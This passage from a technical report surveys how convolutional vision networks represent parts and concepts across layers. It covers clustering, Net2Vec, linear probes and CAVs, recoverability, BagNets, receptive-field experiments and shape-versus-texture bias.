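The researchers displayed the image patches behind each cluster's vectors to see what the cluster contained. Most clusters showed recognisable parts, such as wheels or windows. The parts were larger in higher layers, partly because the patches themselves grow from 44 pixels in pool3 to 100 in pool4 and 212 in pool5. The patches in a pool5 cluster looked less alike, unless the researchers restricted them to the effective receptive field. At pool4, they judged roughly 70% of the clusters to be visually consistent, compared with roughly 30% of single units.

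The clusters were also tested as part detectors. A cluster detected a part wherever the vector was close enough to the cluster's centre, and a detection counted as correct if it lay within 56 pixels of the labelled point. For seven parts of cars, the best clusters in pool4 had a mean average precision of 45, compared with 38 for the best single units and 58 for a classifier trained on the part labels. With labels for 35 parts of cars, clusters scored 53 and single units 36. With only 64 clusters, the mean for the seven parts was 40, still slightly above the best of 512 units, so the advantage doesn't come from having more candidates to choose from.

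Wang and colleagues repeated the test for cars in other layers. Pool3 did worse, which they attribute to a receptive field too small for a whole part. Pool4 and pool5 had similar means, 45 and 47, but differed on individual parts. Wheels scored 92 in pool4 and 83 in pool5, while windscreens scored 51 in pool4 and 61 in pool5. They conclude that pool4 suits small parts and pool5 large ones. Headlights don't fit this explanation, since they are small but scored higher in pool5 (55) than in pool4 (41).

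A pattern across many units can also become a single unit. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert f_p - \mu_v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, f_p \cdot \mu_v$$

so the closest vectors are those with the largest weighted sum $f_p \cdot \mu_v$, which is exactly what a 1×1 filter computes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, describe a modified network with such additional units, one for each cluster. Whether one unit or many represent a wheel is therefore partly a matter of which weighted sums the network happens to compute as units.

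In *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), Chenxi Liu and Alan Yuille, a co-author of both papers, call such studies encouraging but "fairly impressionistic". They note that the studies had not yet allowed researchers to learn models of objects and their parts without labels.

### Learning a weight for every unit

With labelled outlines, one can learn how much each unit should contribute to detecting a concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did this for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using Broden's outlines of 682 concepts. They started with the same thresholds as Network Dissection. If $m_k(p)$ is 1 where unit $k$ exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, the predicted probability that position $p$ belongs to the concept is

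$$M(p) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, m_k(p)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ to match the outlines. Setting all the weights but one to zero gives the single-unit method. A second version averages each feature map over the image and learns weights to predict only whether the concept is present.

The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well on new images as the best single unit.

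| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Recognising that it is present | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

The learned weights did worse mostly on concepts that had fewer than 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the image. These problems affect the training of the weights, especially on the coarse grids of later layers, so the falling percentages in the first row don't necessarily mean that later layers have more units dedicated to one concept.

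In conv5, the quality of the outlines peaked with 8 units for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The peak at 8 is not a reliable estimate of how many units a part needs. A larger set of units can always reproduce a smaller set's result by giving the extra units zero weight, so a decline beyond 8 must come from the training, and Fong and Vedaldi themselves say that training became less stable with more units. A more serious problem, which Schwalbe (2021) raises in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, is that Net2Vec's average IoU for parts was below 0.05, a score that a mask covering the entire image can match. With a different training objective and settings, she obtained much better outlines for parts.

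A single unit also misses many examples of a concept. For concepts such as "dog" and "train", the best unit's mask had no overlap with the object in many images, often because no response exceeded the threshold. The learned combination gave informative outlines for most of the dog and airplane images that Fong and Vedaldi examined, including those with low scores. Units that did well alone tended to get larger weights in the combination, and this correlation was significant for 82% of concepts in conv5. The combinations therefore use the units that Network Dissection finds and add others to cover the cases those units miss.

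The weights also depend on the task. In conv5, the weights for outlining dogs were most similar to those for cats and horses, while the weights for recognising that a dog was present were most similar to those for muzzles and paws, which appear in the same photographs. Training on whole-image labels does little to separate a part from its object, so a muzzle detector trained this way may partly detect dogs.

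Later researchers have continued to compare single units with combinations of units. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses one unit, 16 units and all units as its baselines, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites an experiment in which weighted combinations were on average more coherent than individual units. Sparse autoencoders learn combinations without labels, but Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the evidence that the resulting features are easier to interpret than units as inconclusive. In their own tests on vision transformers, the usual measures of interpretability didn't correlate with one another.

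### Do large and small legs share a direction?

The weights for a part define a direction in the layer's activation space. A leg may be 30 pixels long in one photograph and 150 in another, so it fills different shares of a unit's receptive field, and the network might need a separate direction for each size. Schwalbe tested whether it does for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, a larger network that detects and outlines objects.

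She estimated the height of each person in COCO photographs from the labelled positions of joints and facial features. She then sorted the people into three groups by their height relative to the image: "far" (20% to 38%), "middle" (38% to 71%) and "close" (71% to 133%, where part of the person is outside the picture). For each body part, she learned one direction from all the photographs and one from each group.

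In the layers that worked best, the direction for each group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction for all sizes, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. The "far" group differed most. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two groups could each be this close to the common direction and still be perpendicular to each other. There is better evidence in how the common direction performed. It worked for all three groups, and its results differed between them no more than Schwalbe expected from the way IoU penalises errors on small objects. Training on a single group sometimes even gave worse results on that group. The networks therefore seem to represent legs of different sizes in much the same way, although part of the representation may vary.

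### Where parts peak

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also compared networks that differed in training and depth. The table gives the mean score of the best combinations over the 105 parts. For VGG16, the columns refer to the last layer in each of its final three blocks.

| Network | Training | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet classes | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
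| AlexNet | Places scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| VGG16 | object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet classes | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The scores are highest in the last convolutional layer of each of the five networks. Net2Vec's results also generally improve with depth, except for colours, and Schwalbe found later layers best for most body parts. But when crowd workers named the units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, part units were most common around conv4. In a VGG16 trained on Places, the automatic count of part units peaked two layers before the end.

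Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured part detection. A count of part units gives each unit one label, so a unit that responds to dog heads isn't counted if its label is "dog". As object labels become more common in the last layers, they can displace part labels even if the units detect parts as well as before. Gonzalez-Garcia and his colleagues scored each part separately, and the same unit could help detect several parts. They also enlarged each object to fill the input, which makes its parts bigger and favours layers with large receptive fields.

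Part size also matters within a single measure. Scores for cat's eyes were highest in conv2 and conv3 and fell to about half that in conv4 and conv5, while scores for cat's heads kept rising. A coarser grid can't explain the fall, because the grid spacing stays the same after conv3. The later layers may absorb the eyes into units for whole heads. But the highest score for eyes was only 12, and scores for wheels and torsos show no such decline.

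The training task affects the last layers most. The scores of the AlexNets trained on object detection and on scenes differ by 1.6 points in conv3 and by 6.1 in conv5. The scene network's scores hardly change across the three layers, which fits the researchers' view that a network learns parts to the extent that its task requires them. For networks trained on objects, the evidence suggests that scores for large parts rise up to the last convolutional layer, while scores for at least some small parts peak earlier.

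Comparing the two networks suggests that the receptive field also affects the scores. VGG16's conv3 score, measured at its seventh convolutional layer, where the field is 40 pixels wide, is close to the 14.4 of AlexNet's second layer, where the field is 51 pixels wide. VGG16's tenth layer, with a 92-pixel field, scores about the same as AlexNet's third, with a 99-pixel field. Gonzalez-Garcia and his colleagues attribute VGG16's low conv3 score to the six layers above it, which allow the network to form part detectors later. Receptive field size could explain the low score at least as well, because layers with similar field widths have similar scores, but the two networks also differ in filter size, number of units and accuracy.

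## What can a classifier trained on each layer read out?

The weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned for each concept are one form of linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen layer to test whether a label can be read from it. Most probes need only image labels, not outlines, so researchers can train one on every layer and compare the results. In networks trained on ImageNet, the classes become easier to read with almost every layer. Results for textures, parts and other concepts are harder to interpret because most of these probes combine responses from the whole image. They are therefore not limited to a single receptive field, and some reach high accuracy by detecting a concept's usual surroundings.

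### Probing for the class

Alain and Bengio proposed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If $h_k$ is the vector of layer $k$'s responses to an image, the probe for that layer computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

The expression in brackets gives one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct class a high probability and leaves the network unchanged. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

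Early layers produce too many values for a probe of this kind. The first few layers of Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, produce a few million values per image, so the weights of one probe can take several gigabytes. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each feature map over its positions, which left one number per unit. The table shows how often the probes chose the wrong class out of ImageNet's 1,000.

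| Place in ResNet-50 | Numbers given to the probe | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, last block | 256 | 88% |
| Stage 2, first block | 512 | 87% |
| Stage 2, last block | 512 | 76% |
| Stage 3, first block | 1,024 | 77% |
| Stage 3, last block | 1,024 | 51% |
| Stage 4, first block | 2,048 | 41% |
| Stage 4, last block | 2,048 | 31% |

Probes on deeper layers read from more units, which could explain some of the improvement. But the number of units doubles from stage 1 to stage 2 and again from stage 2 to stage 3, and the error hardly changes at either step. Within stage 3, the error falls by 26 percentage points while the number of units stays the same. Most of the improvement must therefore come from what the blocks compute.

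The network's classification layer is also a linear classifier, so training directly optimizes linear separability only in the features just before it. Alain and Bengio were surprised at how steadily separability improved across the earlier layers, where it is a by-product of training.

### Less information, but easier to read

The data processing inequality is the formal version of the rule that a network never adds information about the image. If $Y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

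$$I(Y; h_{k+1}) \le I(Y; h_k)$$

A small example shows how a layer can lose information and still become easier to read. Take two neighbouring pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), and call it an edge if they differ. No weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ can be positive for both edges, (0,1) and (1,0), and negative for both non-edges, (0,0) and (1,1), because the two edge scores and the two non-edge scores have the same total, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$. Now add a layer with two units:

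$$a_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad a_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The two responses sum to 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on this layer detects edges without error. But a pair of black pixels and a pair of white pixels both produce the responses (0,0), so no later layer can distinguish them.

When probe accuracy rises from layer to layer, the layers have rearranged information into a form that a weighted sum can use. Some of this rearrangement happens without training. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% with depth, with the largest drop after the first nonlinearity. Probe accuracy in a trained network is therefore best compared with accuracy in an untrained network of the same design, because chance is too low a baseline.

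### From a probe to a concept activation vector

To probe for a concept, one replaces the class labels with a yes or no for whether each image contains the concept. The probe then needs only one weight vector $v$, and it estimates the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(v \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the function Fong and Vedaldi used. In 2018, Been Kim and her co-authors named the direction of $v$ the concept activation vector (CAV). Their method, TCAV, tests whether a small step in that direction raises the score of a class.

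Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained CAVs for 148 kinds of object labelled in Broden, including cars, dogs and buildings. For each one, they ran 50 images with the object and 50 without it through a ResNet-50 and recorded the responses in the first block of the last stage. They fitted a logistic regression to these 100 vectors and scaled the weights to length 1:

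$$v_{\text{CAV}} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The probe's decision boundary is a flat surface in the space of possible responses, and the CAV is perpendicular to it. A step along the CAV raises the probe's score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

Usually, more than one direction separates images with a concept from images without it. The block produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 100,352 values per image. With so many values and only 100 images, each of the 148 probes separated its training images perfectly, and many other directions would have done so too. The optimisation algorithm partly determines which direction the procedure returns. A simpler method subtracts the mean response to images without the concept from the mean response to images with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that this works well with few examples but improves little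 with more, probably because a mean gives little weight to a rare counterexample, such as a horse on a beach among horses in pastures.

### Whole feature maps and single positions

Let $a_c(p)$ be the response of unit $c$ at position $p$. Researchers train probes on a layer in three common ways:

| Probe | Score, apart from the constant $b$ |
|---|---|
| Whole map | $\sum_p \sum_c v_c(p)\, a_c(p)$ |
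| Pooled map | $\sum_c \alpha_c \sum_p a_c(p)$ |
| Single position $p$ | $\sum_c \alpha_c\, a_c(p)$ |

The whole-map probe has a separate weight for each unit at each position, while the pooled probe uses the same weight for a unit at every position. Both receive responses from the entire image, even at the first layer. Only the single-position probe is limited to one receptive field.

Suppose a unit in AlexNet's conv2, where receptive fields are 51 pixels wide, responds with 1 at the hub of any wheel and 0 elsewhere. We want to tell photographs of bicycles, whose hubs are 100 pixels apart, from photographs of unicycles. The responses add up to 2 for a bicycle and 1 for a unicycle, so a pooled probe that sums them and applies a threshold of 1.5 is always right. A single-position probe covers at most one hub, and if the wheels look alike, its score at that hub is the same in both photographs.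 Whether a researcher reports that bicycles can be read from conv2 therefore depends on which probe they use.

The pooled probe has only counted hubs, though. It would give the same score to two unicycles any distance apart. A whole-map probe can't reliably detect the distance between hubs either. Take two bicycles, one with hubs at positions $p$ and $p'$ and the other with hubs at $q$ and $q'$. Exchanging their front hubs gives the pairs $p, q'$ and $q, p'$, which are the wrong distance apart. The mismatched pairs occupy the same four positions as the bicycles, so their scores have the same total, and the probe can't place both bicycles above its threshold and both mismatched pairs below it. A linear probe can add up evidence from anywhere in the image, but only a unit whose receptive field contains both places can compute a relation between them.

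A single-position probe can also detect a concept that a pooled probe misses. On a 14 by 14 grid, a door handle that produces a response of 5 at one position raises the mean of the feature map by 5/196, or 0.026. An image without a handle that produces a response of 0.05 at every position raises the mean by 0.05. A pooled probe on this unit would therefore rank the image without a handle higher, while a single-position probe would find the handle easily.

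A pooled probe can also read out size without large receptive fields. In a regression probe, the weighted sum predicts a number, such as the share of the image that an object covers. If a unit responds with 1 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.25 for a dog that fills a quarter of the grid and 0.5 for one that fills half. The mean gives the dog's area exactly, although each receptive field covers only a patch of fur, and a patch from the middle of the fur may look identical in both dogs. A successful regression from a pooled early layer therefore does not show that any unit there detects the size of objects. Schwalbe's finding that one direction works for both large and small legs also does not show that the layer has discarded their size, since the number of positions that respond can still indicate it.

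When labels record only whether a concept is present, pooling does not seem to reduce a probe's accuracy and may improve it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pooled probes identified the concept in 84.8% of new images and whole-map probes in 82.9%, although the pooled probes had 1/49 as many weights. They suggest that concepts mostly correspond to combinations of units and depend little on position, as one would expect when each filter is applied in the same way across the image.

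### Concepts by depth

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, trained pooled concept probes on layers of eight kinds of network, including AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. They fine-tuned the networks on small tasks, such as telling huskies from wolves or classifying architectural styles. For each layer, they averaged each concept probe's probabilities over the images in each class. Colours and textures were most prominent in the early layers and object parts in the deeper ones, the same order seen in single units with Network Dissection and similar methods.

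But a probe's average predicted probability doesn't measure its accuracy. The probes used balanced class weights, which make the images with a concept count as much in total as those without it. A balanced probe that has learned nothing predicts about 0.5, no matter how common the concept is. If a texture appears in 10% of the images and a part in 90%, then as both probes improve, the texture's average falls from 0.5 towards 0.1 and the part's rises towards 0.9. A chart of these averages would seem to show textures fading and parts emerging, even though the probes had become better at detecting both.

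The labels add to the uncertainty. Chorna and colleagues used CLIP to label which concepts were present in the animal photographs. When a part is much more common in one of two animals, a probe can predict the part from the animal's identity, which is easy to read out from the deeper layers of a network trained to tell the two animals apart.

Class information also complicates the results of Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the pooled output of each of ResNet-50's four stages and tested how well their features matched human concepts. For comparison, they used a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. They used linear regression to predict the concept scores from the autoencoder's features. The table gives $R^2$, the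 share of variation in the scores that the regression explained.

| Stage | Units | Autoencoder features | $R^2$, CUB birds | $R^2$, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1,024 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 512 | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The match improves with depth on both datasets, but the perfect score for birds is suspicious. Researchers usually split CUB-200-2011's roughly 11,800 photographs in half, so stage 4 has more features than either half has photographs. A regression with more features than examples can fit its training examples perfectly, whatever the features mean. As a check, Rocchi and colleagues tested autoencoders with random weights on the network's final features. These reached 0.85 for birds, and trained ones of the same size reached 0.96. On ImageNet, the random ones reached 0.32 and the trained ones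 0.71, so the ImageNet results are more informative.

Even those results don't show that the late features detect parts. Rocchi and colleagues used a majority vote to give all images of a class the same concept labels. A photograph of a bird with its bill hidden still has the label for its species' bill shape, and a network can predict that label from the species alone. Much of the jump from 0.31 to 0.78 in the last stage may therefore reflect that the class becomes easier to predict from the features there.

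Another of their measures, the average correlation between each autoencoder feature's direction and the most similar concept direction, shows the opposite trend and is highest in stage 1. For birds, it falls from 0.199 in stage 1 to 0.074 in stage 4, a factor of 2.7. The high value in stage 1 is probably weak evidence about concepts, because chance alone would give a factor of about 2.8. Correlations between random directions shrink with the square root of the number of units, and stage 4 has eight times as many units as stage 1.

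The probes do poorly on early layers because the units there haven't yet combined the evidence into a form that a weighted sum can use. All these probes used pooled responses, so they weren't missing part of the image. The units' small receptive fields could be the reason, or the network could have performed too few steps of computation by that point.

### What a layer discards

If a layer makes some things easier to read, it may do so by discarding others. To see what remains, Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image that produces the same responses as the original. They started from a random image $x$ and changed its pixels to reduce

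$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

where $\Phi(x_0)$ is the layer's response to the original and $R$ penalises unnatural images. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network to produce the image from the responses. As Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise this work, shallow layers preserve photographic detail, while deeper ones keep more of what stays the same when details change. They also point out that such a reconstruction mixes the losses of all layers up to that point with the method's own assumptions about what images look like.

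They therefore measured the loss in one layer at a time. For each convolutional layer, they took filter-sized patches of its input and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's responses. They did this in nine networks trained on ImageNet, training the decoder on patches from 40,000 images and testing it on patches from 8,000 others. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduced.

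In seven of the nine networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, recoverability for filters larger than 1×1 fell from near 1.0 in the first layer to 0.1–0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2, it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79. Recoverability correlated strongly with depth in VGG16 (rank correlation −0.97) but not significantly in ResNet-50 (−0.28), where 1×1 and 3×3 filters alternate.

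How much a layer compresses its input was a more consistent predictor. A 3×3 filter over 128 feature maps reads 9 × 128 = 1,152 numbers. A layer with 128 units reduces these to 128 numbers, a ninefold compression. But the input numbers are correlated, so Spiridonov and colleagues counted only the independent directions needed to capture 98% of their variance and divided that count by the number of units. The table shows this effective compression for four layers in ResNet-50's second stage, all with 1,152 inputs and 128 units.

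| Block | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second block is an exception to the downward trend with depth because its input is less varied. The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks with enough layers to analyse.

Training the filters had a smaller effect. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's filters with random ones and kept its input the same. Averaged over layers, recoverability changed by at most about 0.10 in any network, and it was usually slightly lower with the trained filters. The training task affected recoverability more through the input that reached the deep layers than through their filters. In the last layer of a VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10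 and 0.75 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the gap was similar with random filters. The deep layers probably receive simpler patterns when the network only has to separate ten classes.

These losses apply to a single position. In a 3×3 layer with a stride of 1, each input value falls in nine overlapping windows, so what one position discards may be preserved at its neighbours. A layer with 128 input maps and 128 units compresses each patch ninefold, but its full output contains as many numbers as its full input. A concept can also remain when recoverability is low, because the measure gives most weight to whatever varies most in the patches. A layer can lose two thirds of that variance and still keep the one direction that separates wheels from everything else.

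### Accurate probes that track something else

A control task checks a probe by training it on labels unrelated to the images, such as random ones. With 100 training images and 100,352 values for each, a linear probe can almost always learn random labels perfectly. The perfect separation of all 148 concepts during training is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes any of them, and only accuracy on new images can provide it. Spiridonov and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the patches that their decoders had to reconstruct. Their larger, nonlinear decoders failed because only 58% of the tests stayed below an $R^2$ of 0.1, and the researchers had required 90% in advance. They based their main results on the linear decoder instead.

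Such controls can't detect a probe that has learned a real pattern other than the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for this problem by training probes on images that didn't contain the concept. They first trained an ordinary probe for horses, then collected 50 images without horses that it had mistaken for horse images. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these images from other images without horses. This probe could only have learned something that tends to accompany or resemble horses, perhaps grass or fences.

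The second kind of probe still recognised real examples almost as well. Averaged over the 148 concepts, it was right for 74% of new images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The researchers also put the objects in front of random backgrounds and tested the probes again.

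| Probe | Original images | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map, image labels | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Pooled, image labels | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Whole map, outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Pooled, outlines | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The probe that was most accurate on ordinary photographs lost 28 percentage points on the new images. Probes trained to match the object's outline did worse on the original images but better on the new ones. Maps of the evidence each probe used showed that the ordinary probe for cars relied on wheels and stretches of road, while the one trained on outlines relied on surfaces across the car. Some probes for buildings responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps detecting sky.

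The new backgrounds may make the probes look somewhat worse than they are. Pasted images look unnatural, and this layer's theoretical receptive field is about 300 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. Changing the background can therefore change the network's responses at positions on the horse, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

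## Is it the receptive field or the depth that decides what a layer encodes?

In an ordinary network, the receptive field grows with depth. Researchers have separated the two by building deep networks with small receptive fields, by studying transformers, which can use the whole image from the first layer, and by training networks on images smaller than their receptive fields. Many layers can extract a surprising amount of information from a patch 17 pixels wide, but they can't make up for a small receptive field when the task depends on how distant parts are arranged.

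### Many layers and small receptive fields

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters. The resulting BagNets are almost as deep as the original, but the units in their last layer have receptive fields only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. By the recurrence for receptive fields, one more 3×3 filter at a jump of 4 widens a 9-pixel field to 17 pixels, and another at a jump of 8 widens it to 33.

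A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores over the image:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \Big( b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k(p) \Big)$$

This is the formula for global average pooling with the sums in a different order, so an ordinary ResNet-50 also averages evidence over positions. But the evidence at each position can depend on most of the image in a ResNet-50, while in a BagNet it depends on one small patch, and the average ignores where the patches lie. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does.

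Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues measured how often the correct ImageNet class was among each network's five highest-scoring classes (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018).

| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Share of a 224-pixel image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | over 400 | whole image | 92.9% |

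BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet, although its last units have slightly smaller receptive fields than the units in AlexNet's first pooling layer. Those AlexNet units have receptive fields 19 pixels wide and respond mostly to edges and colours. BagNet-17's additional layers turn simple patterns into evidence for 1,000 classes, using patches of nearly the same size. Small receptive fields therefore can't be the only reason early layers encode simple things.

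The patches with the most evidence for a class often show part of an object, but some only show things that tend to appear in the same photographs. BagNets recognise grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and flamingos by their beaks, which leads to confusion with storks. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence is often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

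### Do ordinary networks also rely on small patches?

A BagNet shows what small patches make possible, but a network with wider receptive fields might work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested this by greying out separate squares of a photograph. If $\ell(x)$ is the score of a class and $\delta_i$ is the change to square $i$, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

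as long as the squares are further apart than its patch width. Greying out all the squares together then costs exactly as much as the sum of the separate losses. In a network that compares distant parts, the two sides can differ, because the effect of losing a wheel may depend on whether the saddle is still visible.

VGG16 mostly added up the evidence from image squares more than 30 pixels apart, although the receptive fields in its last convolutional layer are 196 pixels wide and so large enough to compare distant parts. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 showed stronger interactions between the squares. VGG16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge replaced the photographs with synthetic versions that kept the statistics of local features but lost the overall arrangement.

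A wide receptive field does seem to change what a layer's units encode. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimates how many units in a layer encode shape and how many encode texture, and compares BagNets with a standard ResNet-50. It reports that as the receptive field shrinks, fewer units encode shape and more encode texture. Even the standard ResNet-50 has far more texture units than shape units.

### Equal depth and different receptive fields

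Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, varied the receptive field more systematically. They built five residual networks, each with ten residual units of three convolutional layers, that differed only in the width of the middle filter in each unit. The receptive fields in the last layer were 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide. The paper calls these widths "effective receptive fields" (ERF), but its definition matches what this report calls the theoretical receptive field.

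The researchers trained the networks on ImageNet, Sketchy and Animals. Sketchy contains about 75,000 line drawings in 125 classes, with outlines but no surface texture, and Animals contains about 37,000 colour photographs in 50 classes. On both Sketchy and Animals, accuracy rose with the width of the receptive field and then levelled off, but the width mattered much more for the sketches. A patch of fur 11 pixels wide may be enough to identify an animal, but a patch of a sketch the same size contains at most a few strokes, which could belong to many objects.

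Wider filters also have more weights, which could explain the improvement. As a control, Farahat and colleagues took the network with 11-pixel fields and added units until it had as many weights as the one with 227-pixel fields. Its accuracy rose only slightly. On the sketches, it did worse than a network of normal size with 15-pixel fields, so widening the fields by 4 pixels helped more than adding all those weights.

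### Scrambling the features

The network with wide receptive fields might still use them only to collect more local evidence, without regard to arrangement. Farahat and colleagues therefore trained a network with small fields, froze it, and placed a second network on top. The second network had four residual units and could combine features from across the whole image. They trained it in three versions:

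| Version of the second network | Adds layers | Combines positions | Keeps the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 filters | yes | yes | yes |
| 1×1 filters | yes | no | yes |
| 3×3 filters, scrambled input | yes | yes | no |

The scrambled version received the same features, but a fixed random rule had moved each position's features elsewhere on the grid. A 3×3 filter then combined features from nine unrelated places, so it could collect evidence from all over the image but couldn't easily learn that a wheel belongs below a window. Scrambling the features rather than the image avoids cutting through parts and creating artificial edges.

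With small-field networks underneath, the first version improved accuracy greatly on the sketches but only a little on Animals and ImageNet. The version with 1×1 filters improved accuracy slightly on all three, so additional depth alone helped little once a deep network had already processed the patches. The scrambled version didn't improve accuracy on Animals or ImageNet. On the sketches it helped less than the first version, and only when the networks underneath had 11- and 23-pixel fields. For sketches, then, most of the benefit of a wide receptive field came from the arrangement of the features.

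Individual ImageNet classes differed widely from the average. The researchers scrambled the features of the trained first version during testing and compared each class's F1 score, which combines missed examples and false detections, with its score before scrambling. When the layers below the scrambling had 11-pixel receptive fields, ImageNet classes kept between 5% and 91% of their score. Classes with distinctive surfaces, such as zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, lost the least, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts lost much more. In Animals, every class kept at least 61%.

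Even for sketches, widening the receptive fields beyond 47 pixels had little effect. A square of that size covers about 4% of the image, so Farahat and colleagues conclude that the networks combine features up to an intermediate size and don't use the global shape of objects. They suggest that intermediate features are the most useful for classification, because simpler ones occur in too many classes and more complex ones are missing from too many examples.

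They also looked for the smallest crop of each image that a network still recognised. They took four overlapping crops, one from each corner, with 75% of the image's height and width, enlarged them to full size, and repeated the process on those that the network classified correctly. Networks with wider fields recognised smaller crops, which the researchers take as a sign of more specific features. But enlarging a crop also puts small receptive fields at a disadvantage. After five rounds, the crop covers 53 pixels of the original width, and an 11-pixel field on the enlarged crop covers fewer than 3 of those pixels.

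### Texture or shape?

Whether ordinary networks use the arrangement of parts is also at issue in a long dispute over texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues created 1,280 images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. The usual summary of such a test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

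$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match each cue. The ratio ignores answers that match neither. In the test by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, for example, AlexNet had a shape bias of 38%, although almost half its answers matched neither.

In the experiment by Geirhos and his co-authors, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG16. This order doesn't follow receptive field size, since AlexNet has the highest shape bias of the four networks but the smallest receptive field in its last convolutional layer.

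The researchers then replaced the textures in ImageNet's training images with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. Its architecture and receptive fields were the same as the original ResNet-50's, so the original's low shape bias came from its training, not from an inability to detect shapes.

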